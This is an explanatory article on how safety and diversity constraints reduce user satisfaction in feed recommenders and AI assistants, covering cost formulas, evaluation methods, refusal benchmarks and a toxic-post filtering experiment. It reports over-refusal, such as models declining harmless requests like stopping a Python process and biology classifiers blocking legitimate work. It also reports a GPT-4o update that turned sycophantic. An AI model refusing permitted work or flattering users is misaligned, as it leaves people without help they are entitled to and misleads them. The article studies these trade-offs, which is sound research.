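# The cost to user satisfaction of adding safety or diversity constraints to recommenders and AI assistants

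## What is given up, and for what

A recommender picks and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. An assistant is a language model product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests and carries out tasks. Companies tune each system to raise a score, which is called the system's primary objective. For a recommender, the score is typically a prediction of what users will click or how long they will watch, and for an assistant it is a rating of how good the answers are.

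The same companies also put requirements on these systems that have little to do with the score. A video feed may have to cover more than one topic and exclude gore, and an assistant may have to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A constraint is a requirement that the system must meet regardless of the effect on its primary objective. Adding a constraint can never raise the best score a system could reach, because every feed or answer that satisfies it was already available without it. It can lower that score, sometimes by a lot. Researchers and companies disagree about how big the loss usually is and whether users are worse off when the score falls.

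### How a recommender orders items

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the core that most recommenders share. The system uses logs of past behaviour to learn a scoring function, s(u, i, c), which estimates the value of showing item i to user u in context c (such as the time of day or the device). It scores a large pool of candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order. In matrix factorization, an older method whose basic idea survives in current systems, the model describes each user and each item by a list of 20 to 100 numbers. It computes the score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Titanic* gets a high score for a user whose numbers lean toward romance.

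On a social feed the score usually merges many predictions. In the code that X published for its For You feed, as updated in May 2026, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking the post, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \sum \text{weight} \times P(\text{action})$$

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post the user would probably mute ranks lower. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a similar process for posts from friends and followed pages. Facebook removes posts flagged for breaking its rules, uses a lightweight model to narrow the rest to about 500, then scores and sorts those.

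Safety constraints can act before scoring, as when Facebook removes flagged posts, or after it, as when X filters the top posts it has selected for spam, violence and gore. Variety is harder to enforce because it is a property of the whole list. X's model scores each post separately, so a fifth post by one author gets the same score whether or not the other four are already in the feed. A separate step then has to lower the scores of further posts by the same author. Facebook likewise adjusts its ranking so that users don't get several videos in a row. Better prediction wouldn't remove the need for such steps. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even perfectly accurate scores would concentrate attention on the top of the list, because a tiny difference in score can make a large difference in who gets seen.

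### How an assistant learns, and what guards it

Training an AI assistant also involves weighting different goals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Engineers first train a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals rates each response, and the model is updated to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Changing the relative weights of these signals changes how the assistant behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been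 limiting flattery. GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Some refusals come from this training, but companies also add layers around the finished model. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and flags those that look dangerous. When a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, triggers the biology classifier, it goes to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of Fable 5, people using Anthropic's own apps got an answer from the weaker fallback model, while developers using the programming interface got an outright refusal unless they had switched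 a fallback on.

Classifiers can flag harmless requests (false positives) or miss dangerous ones (false negatives), and a company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Many biologists could still have been frustrated by the remaining sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

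### The cost of a constraint

The cost of a constraint is the share of the best attainable primary objective that the system loses when someone imposes it:

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{best value with the constraint}}{\text{best value without it}}$$

In a feed with ten slots, the user's favourite topic can fill every slot with items worth 5 minutes of viewing each, for a total of 50 minutes. If a rule reserves two slots for another topic, and the best items on that topic are worth 4 minutes each, the total falls to 8 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 48 minutes, a loss of 4%. If they are worth 1 minute each, the same rule reduces the total to 42 minutes, a loss of 16%. The loss per slot is the gap between the item removed and the best item that can replace it. The share of slots affected only sets an upper limit: changing two slots out of ten can't reduce viewing time by more than 20%, even if the user finds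 the other topic worthless.

Engineers often replace the fixed rule with a bonus. The system then maximises total minutes plus a penalty weight times the number of slots on the other topic. The penalty weight sets how much of the primary objective the system will give up for one unit of the constrained quantity. De Pasquale and colleagues call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint must hold every time. In the case above where each switch loses 1 minute, any weight over 1 minute makes switching worthwhile; where each switch loses 4 minutes, the weight must exceed 4. When the items are identical, all ten slots switch together once the weight passes the threshold. Real topics have a few good items and many weaker ones, which makes the weight easier to use. Suppose the other topic's best five items are worth 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes.

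| Slots on the other topic | Best total (minutes) | Cost | Price of the last slot (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 49 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 48 | 4% | 1 |
| 3 | 46 | 8% | 2 |
| 4 | 43 | 14% | 3 |
| 5 | 39 | 22% | 4 |

With a penalty weight of 1.5 minutes, the optimum is two slots for the other topic, and with a weight of 2.5 it is three. Together, the rows trace part of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither of two goals can improve without the other getting worse. A feed that gives two slots to the other topic and earns only 45 minutes lies below the frontier, and better choices could add 3 minutes without reducing variety. The formula compares two optima, and a real platform may be at neither. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large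 platforms. They report that ranking formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, and that there is no agreed way to find the weights that best keep users coming back.

The loss from a diversity rule also depends on the period over which the rule applies. Suppose a recommender shows ten items a day, and a user spends 5 minutes on each item from their main topic, or 100 minutes over two days. They would spend 4 minutes on each item from another topic on Monday, but only 1 minute on Tuesday. Requiring two items from the other topic each day gives 48 + 42 = 90 minutes, a loss of 10%. Requiring four over the two days allows all four to be shown on Monday, if there are enough good items, which gives 46 + 50 = 96 minutes, a loss of 4%. The two-day rule can't require a larger loss than the daily rule, because any schedule that satisfies the daily rule also satisfies the two-day rule.

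Other fields use similar formulas. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), which studies rules for selecting people, defines the price of fairness as the highest value of the same ratio over all possible cases. If the two feeds above were the only cases, the price of fairness would be 16%. The paper proves that in a single round of selection the worst case can come arbitrarily close to 100%, though the cost may usually be small. For AI models the usual term is alignment tax, the ability or usefulness a model loses when it is made safer. GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts extra developer time and computing power. Its two extremes are "no tax" (a cost of 0 in the formula), where a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, and "max tax" (a cost of 1), where making the system safe destroys all its performance.

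### Measures of variety and of harm

Three common measures of variety can give conflicting results for the same feed. Similarity within a list is the average similarity over all pairs of items. If two items count as 1 when they share a topic and 0 when they don't, a ten-slot feed on a single topic scores 1. If two of the slots go to a second topic, 29 of the 45 pairs match and the score falls to 0.64. Coverage is the number of topics that appear, which is two in this case. Minimum exposure requires that each type of item, or each producer, get at least a set share of slots. If the two slots are instead split between a second and a third topic, similarity barely changes (0.62) and coverage rises to three, but the feed no longer meets a rule that the second topic must have two slots.

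Earlier work found that guaranteeing every producer a minimum amount of exposure does not reduce consumers' utility when each consumer gets one recommendation and consumers far outnumber producers. The intuition is that, among so many consumers, someone already wants each producer's item. *Equity by Design?* (2026) also tested longer lists. The guarantee barely reduced consumers' average utility at one item per consumer, but cut it by 10–30% at five or ten items, depending on the dataset. The paper attributes the lack of loss in the one-item case to differences in taste. When most consumers want the same few producers, some have to receive an item they like less.

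For feeds, the standard safety measure is prevalence, the share of all impressions (single showings of an item to a user) that go to items breaking the platform's rules, so one viral post can count for more than a thousand posts nobody sees. Assistants need two measures. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the assistant helps with, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines because they resemble harmful ones. The two have to be read together, since an assistant that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful compliance but is useless.

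Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model helped with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The test prompts were in seven languages, and the classifiers that guard the product were turned off. With no system prompt, 5.33% of the model's responses to harmful requests gave some help with the harm, under deliberately strict grading, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt of the claude.ai website, harmful compliance fell to 0.47% and over-refusal rose to 0.34%. For this model, then, the extra instructions reduced harmful compliance by much more than they increased over-refusal. This trade-off does not always hold between models. On the same website, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on both measures, with 0.80% harmful compliance and 1.54% over-refusal. Neither rate is a cost as the formula defines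 it, because that also depends on how often real users send such borderline requests and how much worse off a refusal leaves them.

### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

The ten-slot example counted minutes, but a company might also care about other things. Engagement is what users do with items: clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Retention is whether they keep coming back, measured for example by daily active users. User satisfaction is how good they judge their experience to be, as distinct from how much they use the product. Platforms mostly rank by predicted engagement, partly because it is "easy to measure," as the researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*.

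Engagement, retention and what users say they like can move in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. AI assistants have a similar problem. Users in OpenAI's small pre-launch test of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, but OpenAI later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

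Platforms survey users about single items ("Is this post worth your time?") and about the product as a whole, but these surveys can miss changes in satisfaction. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users rarely choose anything below 4 when a survey offers a scale from 1 to 5, and that most ranking changes move overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect. A constraint that leaves measured satisfaction unchanged may therefore still have made users less satisfied.

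The size of the loss also depends on the level at which a company measures it. A ranking formula uses predicted clicks for one user and one item. A launch test measures actual clicks and views over a week or two. A team's goals may be based on a 6-to-12-month comparison with a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version. The highest level is company-wide figures such as daily active users or revenue. A 4% loss in predicted minutes could lead to a larger loss in daily users, no loss, or a gain.

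There are three views of how much these constraints reduce user satisfaction. The first is that the loss is real and can be large, because people know what they enjoy and need, and using a recommendation slot or an answer for something else makes the product worse for them. The second is that the loss is small when the constraint is well designed, so that good substitutes fill the varied slots and the assistant refuses only requests that are in fact dangerous. The third is that the apparent loss comes mostly from measuring the wrong thing, since clicks, time spent and quick ratings can fall while users are no worse off, or are better off.

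## How the cost is measured

The cost formula compares a system with and without a constraint, but nobody can observe both for the same user at the same moment. Every method therefore has to estimate the unobserved case from other data, such as old logs or a second group of users. Which of the three views seems right depends partly on which of these estimates one trusts.

### Four levels of "maximising"

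The claim that platforms maximise engagement could refer to any of the four levels mentioned earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish by what companies track and how they measure it.

| Level | Typical quantity | What the company compares |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue | Nothing: the figure is a total for the whole platform |
| Holdout goal | Change in daily active users or impressions | Users with and without a set of new features, over 6–12 months |
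| Launch test | Change in clicks or impressions | Users with and without one change, over 1–2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Predicted chance of a click | Items competing for a place in one user's feed |

A constraint can only lower predicted clicks, the lowest-level measure, or leave them unchanged. A company whose total daily users rise after it adds a diversity rule can't tell whether the rule helped, because it has no comparison group. On measures between these two levels, a constraint may lower one and raise another. Most platforms give quality scores, such as how informative or spammy an item is, substantial weight in their formulas. Cunningham and colleagues infer that these platforms give up some engagement, at least in the short run, and many of the staff at their workshop believed that the scores raise long-term retention.

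The level at which the cost is measured also affects which constraints a company keeps. Individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, according to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*. Such a team has a reason to reject a change that loses clicks in a two-week test, even if it would gain users over a year.

### Replaying old logs

The least expensive method uses a log of past behaviour instead of live users. Researchers hide part of the log, train the recommender on the rest and check how many of the hidden clicks it predicts. A common score is Recall@20, the share of hidden clicks that the system ranks among its top 20 items. If a diversity rule lowers Recall@20 from 0.20 to 0.19, the measured cost is 5%. According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), such offline evaluation dominates academic work, partly because most academics have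 no access to live platforms.

The log contains reactions only to items the user came across. Suppose a diversity rule puts a jazz track in a rock fan's list. If the old system never offered this listener any jazz, the hidden plays probably include none, and the track scores zero even if the listener would have loved it. Replay therefore tends to overstate how much variety reduces user satisfaction. It also favors popular items, which are easy to predict but often useless to recommend because people have already seen them elsewhere. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) cites earlier work in which ranking algorithms by offline accuracy could produce the exact reverse of their ranking by live click rate.

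Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, tested replay against much fuller data. They used 51 people's judgments of a large pool of film recommendations, and a short-video dataset in which 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. They ranked about a hundred versions of common recommenders by ordinary replay and again by the fuller data, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). When the target was a list of ten films that users were very interested in watching, the best replay design reached only 0.29. For videos, every design scored between −0.17 and −0.59. They caution that the video data lacked time order and that some models may have scored worse because the test treated watch time as a rating. Still, if replay can put whole models in the wrong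 order, a 3% cost measured by replay alone could be a gain in live use.

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) proposes using a language model to judge which of two lists a given user would prefer, as a filter before live tests. The method assumes that people who liked certain items will prefer lists of similar ones. This may be adequate for comparing two ordinary recommenders, but it biases the test against more varied lists.

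### Sweeping the penalty weight

A single comparison measures the loss in user satisfaction at only one level of strictness. To get the whole Pareto frontier, engineers set a penalty weight, run the system, record both satisfaction and how well the constraint is met, and repeat with other weights. Maksai and colleagues did this for news recommenders by ranking articles on a weighted mix of accuracy and coverage, which produced a curve for each algorithm. Where one curve lies above another, the first algorithm is more accurate at the same coverage, so only settings on the outermost curve are worth testing live. The curves also separate the effect of the constraint from the quality of the algorithm. A company that introduces a diversity rule along with a better model may see no loss in satisfaction, even though the new model would have done better without the rule.

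Sweeping the weight can skip points on the frontier. In the ten-slot feed described earlier, the first two slots given to the other topic each lose 1 minute. The best feed gives that topic no slots when the weight is below 1 and two slots when it is just above 1, so no weight makes the one-slot feed the only best one. A weighted sum misses any stretch where the frontier bends inward, and reaching those points requires a hard constraint. A more common problem is that the values on both axes come from replayed logs.

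Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested a range of weights on live visitors to the German online retailer OTTO. They trained one model that takes the weights on predicting clicks and predicting orders as an input, so it could produce any balance between the two. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly split visitors into five groups, each with a different balance, and showed each group about 5.3 million recommendations. A 1% rise in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% rise in the click rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Replay predicted live behaviour in this test, perhaps because the groups differed only in the weights, whereas Parajuli and colleagues compared very different models. A company could measure the cost of a diversity rule in the same way, although the OTTO test involved neither variety nor safety.

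### Short live tests and the users they need

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the constrained system and others to the current one, and compares the averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance, so the main question is how many users it takes to outweigh chance. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for the number in each group:

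$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much users differ from one another, and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the change has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) suggests that teams without earlier results set δ to the smallest effect that would matter in practice. On a large platform, this effect is very small. For example, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, it tracked a 0.5% fall in watch time, which later reversed.

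Time spent varies widely, since some people scroll for hours and many barely open the app. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, detecting a 0.5% loss takes 16 × 1.5² / 0.005² = 1.44 million users per group. Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many users, because the effect is squared in the formula.

| Loss in time spent to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 |
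| 5% | 14,400 |
| 2% | 90,000 |
| 1% | 360,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,440,000 |

The width of a study's confidence interval matters more than whether its result is statistically significant. Suppose a study of 5,000 people, half of them under the constraint, finds no difference in average time spent, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 8% to a gain of about 8%. "No significant loss" would be a correct summary, but a platform worried about a 0.5% loss would have learned almost nothing.

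Adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour reduces the number of users a test needs. If time spent before the test has a correlation of 0.8 with time spent during it, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and the required sample falls from 1.44 million users per group to about 520,000. That is still far more than most outside researchers can get. A two-week launch test may also be too short for users to get used to a different feed or to give up on it, and a larger sample doesn't fix that.

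### Long holdouts

A holdout runs for months or years, so it can pick up slow changes in habit. The result is usually a difference in daily active users, impressions or time spent. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they keep holdout groups on feeds ordered by time, and that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often.

Such figures measure the combined effect of all the differences between the two rankings, not the value of ranking by engagement alone. The comparison group gets the full production ranking, which has many terms besides predicted engagement, and the "chronological" group typically still gets some quality filters and diversity rules. Similarly, a holdout from a year of safety changes measures their combined effect, so a rule that lowered satisfaction may be hidden among several that helped.

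People who quit during the test can also distort the measured cost. A company can still compare time spent fairly if it counts their time after quitting as zero. But if it averages only over users who are still active, a constraint that drives away the least satisfied users can appear to raise satisfaction.

### Re-ranking a feed from outside

Researchers without access to a platform's algorithm can still change what volunteers see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension that 9,386 people kept for at least a week. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first posts (50 on X and Reddit) to the researchers' server, where one of five alternative rankers reordered, added or removed posts. The control group's posts went through the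 same server but came back in their original order. The server always waited 500 milliseconds before answering, so that differences in loading time wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the ranking.

This design lets researchers test live feeds independently and collect survey answers and behaviour from the same people. However, it misses much of their social media use, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most use happens on phones. The extension also left ads and posts without text where they were. Only about 55% of the people who installed it ended up in the sample, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which keeps the comparison fair, but people who keep a research extension installed for months may not be typical users.

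The effects on time spent were small and differed in direction between platforms, so it matters how small a change the study could detect. Before the rankers were switched on, the standard deviation of participants' time on Facebook was about twice the mean, and on X nearly four times. With that much variation, a simple comparison between groups would need about 2.8 million users per group on Facebook, and 9.6 million on X, to detect a 0.5% loss. Stray and colleagues could detect much smaller changes than a simple comparison of their sample would have allowed, because they followed each person daily and compared them with their own earlier behaviour. Given their standard error for the three platforms combined, the smallest change they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.3 minutes a day, or roughly 3.5% of average use.

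### Creators and friends

All these live experiments change what some users see and then measure those same users, so they leave out how creators respond. Suppose a platform tests the earlier rule of two slots in ten for a second topic on only 1% of users, and the measured cost is 16% because that topic's best items are worth 1 minute each. Creators have little reason to react, because 99% of their audience still gets the old feed. If the platform applied the rule to everyone, good creators might move into the second topic, and once its best items were worth 4 minutes each, the cost would be 4%. The cost could also rise if creators on the main topic lost viewers and posted less.

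Users in the test group also share posts with friends in the control group, so part of the constraint's effect reaches both groups and is missing from the measured difference between them. If the constraint makes shared posts a little duller, the test understates the loss in satisfaction.

Cunningham and colleagues report that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, since creators would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it, and it doesn't tell us how time spent would change. A company could capture more of these reactions by publishers and creators if it assigned whole countries or clusters of friends to one version. But it would then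 compare dozens or thousands of units instead of millions, so small losses would be very hard to detect.

### Votes between two answers

For assistants, the nearest thing to a click is a vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter a request, receive answers from two models and pick the better one. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β such that

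$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

A gap of 0.2 between two models' scores means that the higher-scoring model wins about 55% of the time. To measure the cost of a constraint this way, a company would enter the same model with and without the constraint. Telling a 49% win rate from 50% takes about 20,000 votes. Even then, the win rate measures how often people prefer one answer, not how much better it is, so it can't be converted into a percentage of user satisfaction lost.

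Voters also respond to presentation. Li and colleagues added differences in length and formatting to the model, and length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. If safety training makes answers shorter, some of the lost votes are due to length rather than the constraint. The correction may also remove too much, because longer answers are sometimes better when they include more reasoning. Li and colleagues note that their data can't separate this benefit from the effect of length itself.

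A vote records what the person asking wanted at that moment. An assistant that refuses to help with a weapon may lose to one that gives instructions, and the vote doesn't reflect the interests of anyone the weapon might hurt. Votes are therefore a reasonable measure of how much a refusal reduces the requester's satisfaction, but a poor guide to whether the refusal was right.

### Benchmarks for refusals

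Researchers can instead write the requests themselves and label them in advance as harmful or harmless. They then run both kinds through a model to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal together. One such benchmark includes the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused to answer it.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran four benchmarks on 21 models that anyone can download. They found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it helped with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and helped with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and helped with 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless requests and helped with none of the harmful ones.

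These results show that a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests, but not that a particular model can be made stricter without refusing more of them. The 21 models differ in size and training, so a skilled model can do better than a weak one on both rates even if making either stricter would lead it to refuse more harmless requests. Measuring the effect of a constraint requires testing the same model at several levels of strictness, as in a sweep of the penalty weight.

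Refusal rates also depend on the test. Airavata, a model developed in India, refused 40.70% of harmless requests on one benchmark and 1.56% on another. The harm that a constraint prevents is harder to measure than the refusals it adds. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models to grade the answers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one grader and 1.12% according to the other.

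The effect of over-refusal depends on how often users send borderline requests. If one real request in a thousand resembles the harmless ones in the test, an assistant with an 11% over-refusal rate would wrongly refuse about one request in 9,000. The same rate would be a serious problem for a toxicologist whose requests are all of this kind.

### Asking users

Surveys are the most direct way to measure user satisfaction. Platforms usually ask about single items, on a small random sample of views. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using such surveys. Random sampling is an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small share of users. Platforms then train models on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said, but the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers,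 so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Results also depend on wording. Asking whether a post makes you angry gives different results from asking whether it would make people angry.

Item surveys are better suited to measuring the effects of safety constraints than those of diversity constraints. A user may rate each of ten similar videos as worth their time and still find the feed as a whole monotonous. Measuring that requires a question about the session or the product, which again needs a large sample. If half of users say they are satisfied, detecting a fall of half a percentage point takes 160,000 answers per group. With a 2% response rate, the company would have to ask 8 million people in each group.

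More specific questions are better at detecting effects. Stray and colleagues asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. An index combining the answers moved by a detectable 0.04 standard deviations, while their measure of general well-being showed no clear effect. They also put short questions in the feed, but got fewer than 3,000 answers to each and found no significant effects.

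Asking people questions can change how they behave or answer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to show its in-feed questions to only half of each group, to check whether the questions were affecting the results (*Dependent Variables*).

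## The view that constraints carry a real and sometimes large cost

The case for a large loss in user satisfaction starts from the claim that a system already showing each user the best items available can't raise its score by giving some of them up. The second claim is that safety rules tend to remove the items people react to most. If both are right, a rule against harmful content removes items from the top of the ranking, and the system has to replace them with weaker ones.

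### Losing the best items

The logic applies whether the score is clicks, retention or satisfaction, but only if the system actually maximises that score. If a company tunes a feed for clicks, or tunes it badly, a constraint could raise satisfaction.

A rule costs nothing only if one of the best feeds already satisfies it. Otherwise, the size of the loss depends on which items the rule removes. Suppose a pool holds 100 items worth 5.00, 4.95, 4.90 minutes of viewing and so on down, and the feed shows the top ten, for a total of 47.75 minutes. A rule that bans ten items at random will typically remove one from the feed. The eleventh item, worth 4.50 minutes, takes its place, and the loss is about 0.6%. A rule that bans the ten highest-scoring items replaces the whole feed, and the loss is 10.5%. Both rules ban a tenth of the pool. (An assistant that refuses a request has no eleventh item to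 move up, so the person asking may lose the whole value of the answer.)

### What people react to

Much of the evidence that harmful items rank near the top comes from the platforms themselves. Many participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, and said they were large enough to cause serious problems in ranking. The correlations were stronger for political and health content, and for posts that had been reshared through long chains. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that items with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. Another, from 2020, found that among the top 1–2% of posts by reach, users called fewer than average "good for the world" and more "bad for the world".

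Outside researchers have found similar patterns. In work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, each additional moral and emotional word in a tweet was associated with a 12% higher chance of sharing, and people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. A randomised experiment by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, suggested that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotional and hostile political posts compared with a chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that an engagement-based algorithm tested on Bluesky, a smaller network, also amplified moral and emotional content.

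Not all such evidence is sound, because platforms choose which items people see. Suppose engagement and quality each take the values 1, 2 or 3, all nine combinations are equally common, and the platform shows only items whose two scores add up to at least 4. Among the items shown, those with engagement 1 have an average quality of 3, those with engagement 2 average 2.5, and those with engagement 3 average 2. The scores look negatively related even though they are unrelated in the full pool. Lists of popular posts also can't establish a link between popularity and low quality without the failure rate for ordinary posts. Between 60% and 80% of Facebook's most-viewed posts in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied, but ordinary posts may fail just as often.

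Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones can also mislead. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feeds used quality terms as well as engagement, so the increase isn't clear evidence that engagement ranking favours trustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants knew of these problems and still thought there was often enough evidence to infer a negative relationship.

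According to Cunningham, clickbait, spam and scams get clicks but drive people away, so a rule against them can raise retention. Sensitive content, Cunningham's term for nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan posts, typically gets clicks and also keeps people coming back. Platforms that surveyed users about such posts were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. If this is right, the loss from a rule against sensitive content would persist after a year and would appear in measures of satisfaction as well as clicks. However, the survey results are mixed, and users in Milli and colleagues' experiment did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them.

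### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to test whether removing harmful posts makes people use a platform less, which correlations can't settle. In summer 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did. Then, without notice, it hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them for six weeks.

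The extension sent each piece of text to a classifier that predicts what fraction of human raters would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second. This removed 7.2% of content on Twitter, 6.3% on YouTube (where it covered only comments) and 4.9% on Facebook. The average toxicity of the content the treated group saw fell by 73%.

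| Platform | Change in active time per day | Relative change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% | −15% to −4% |
| YouTube | −0.6 minutes | −6.8% | −13% to −1% |
| Twitter | −0.4 minutes | −1.5% | −10% to +7% |

The number of ads Facebook displayed fell by 2.3 a day, or 27%. On Twitter it fell by about 6%, though the evidence for that is weaker. The counts include ads the extension hid, so the fall comes from people scrolling less. The effect on engagement was larger for people who had seen more toxic content before the test.

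The Facebook result is surprisingly large for the amount of content removed. If every item held attention equally and independently of the others, hiding 4.9% of the content would reduce time by at most 4.9%. Toxic posts may hold more attention than others, or lead to further activity such as reading the replies. Participants did open comment sections 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. But the confidence interval for the reduction in Facebook time starts at about 4%, so the true loss could be proportional to the content hidden.

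Time on 38 other sites, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. The estimated falls on the three platforms add up to about 2.3 minutes, so competitors may have gained most of the time these platforms lost. A platform that adopted the rule alone would therefore risk losing users' time to competitors. The shift also suggests that participants found the filtered feeds less worth their time, although they lost less than the platforms did because they could go elsewhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the same pattern of less time, fewer ads and a shift to other platforms in the abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision.

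When the extension hid a post in this experiment, the next post moved up to fill the gap, much as it would if the platform had filtered its own ranked list. The filter was cruder within conversations. On Twitter, hiding a reply in a thread also hid every later reply, and a short comment section might have no other comment to replace a hidden one. The platforms also didn't know what the extension was doing, so they kept sending the treated group as many toxic posts as the control group and never looked for other posts these people might like. A platform applying the rule itself could look for such posts, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss.

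There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. The extension didn't work on phones, and participants said they spent only about 56% of their Facebook time on desktop computers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also argue that changing a feed doesn't by itself drive people away. They cite an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed people less content from like-minded sources, with no effect on time spent. The topics in the filtered feeds also barely changed, so the toxicity seems to be what mattered. The 9% is therefore a fair first estimate for a blunt filter on Facebook, though with wide error bars.

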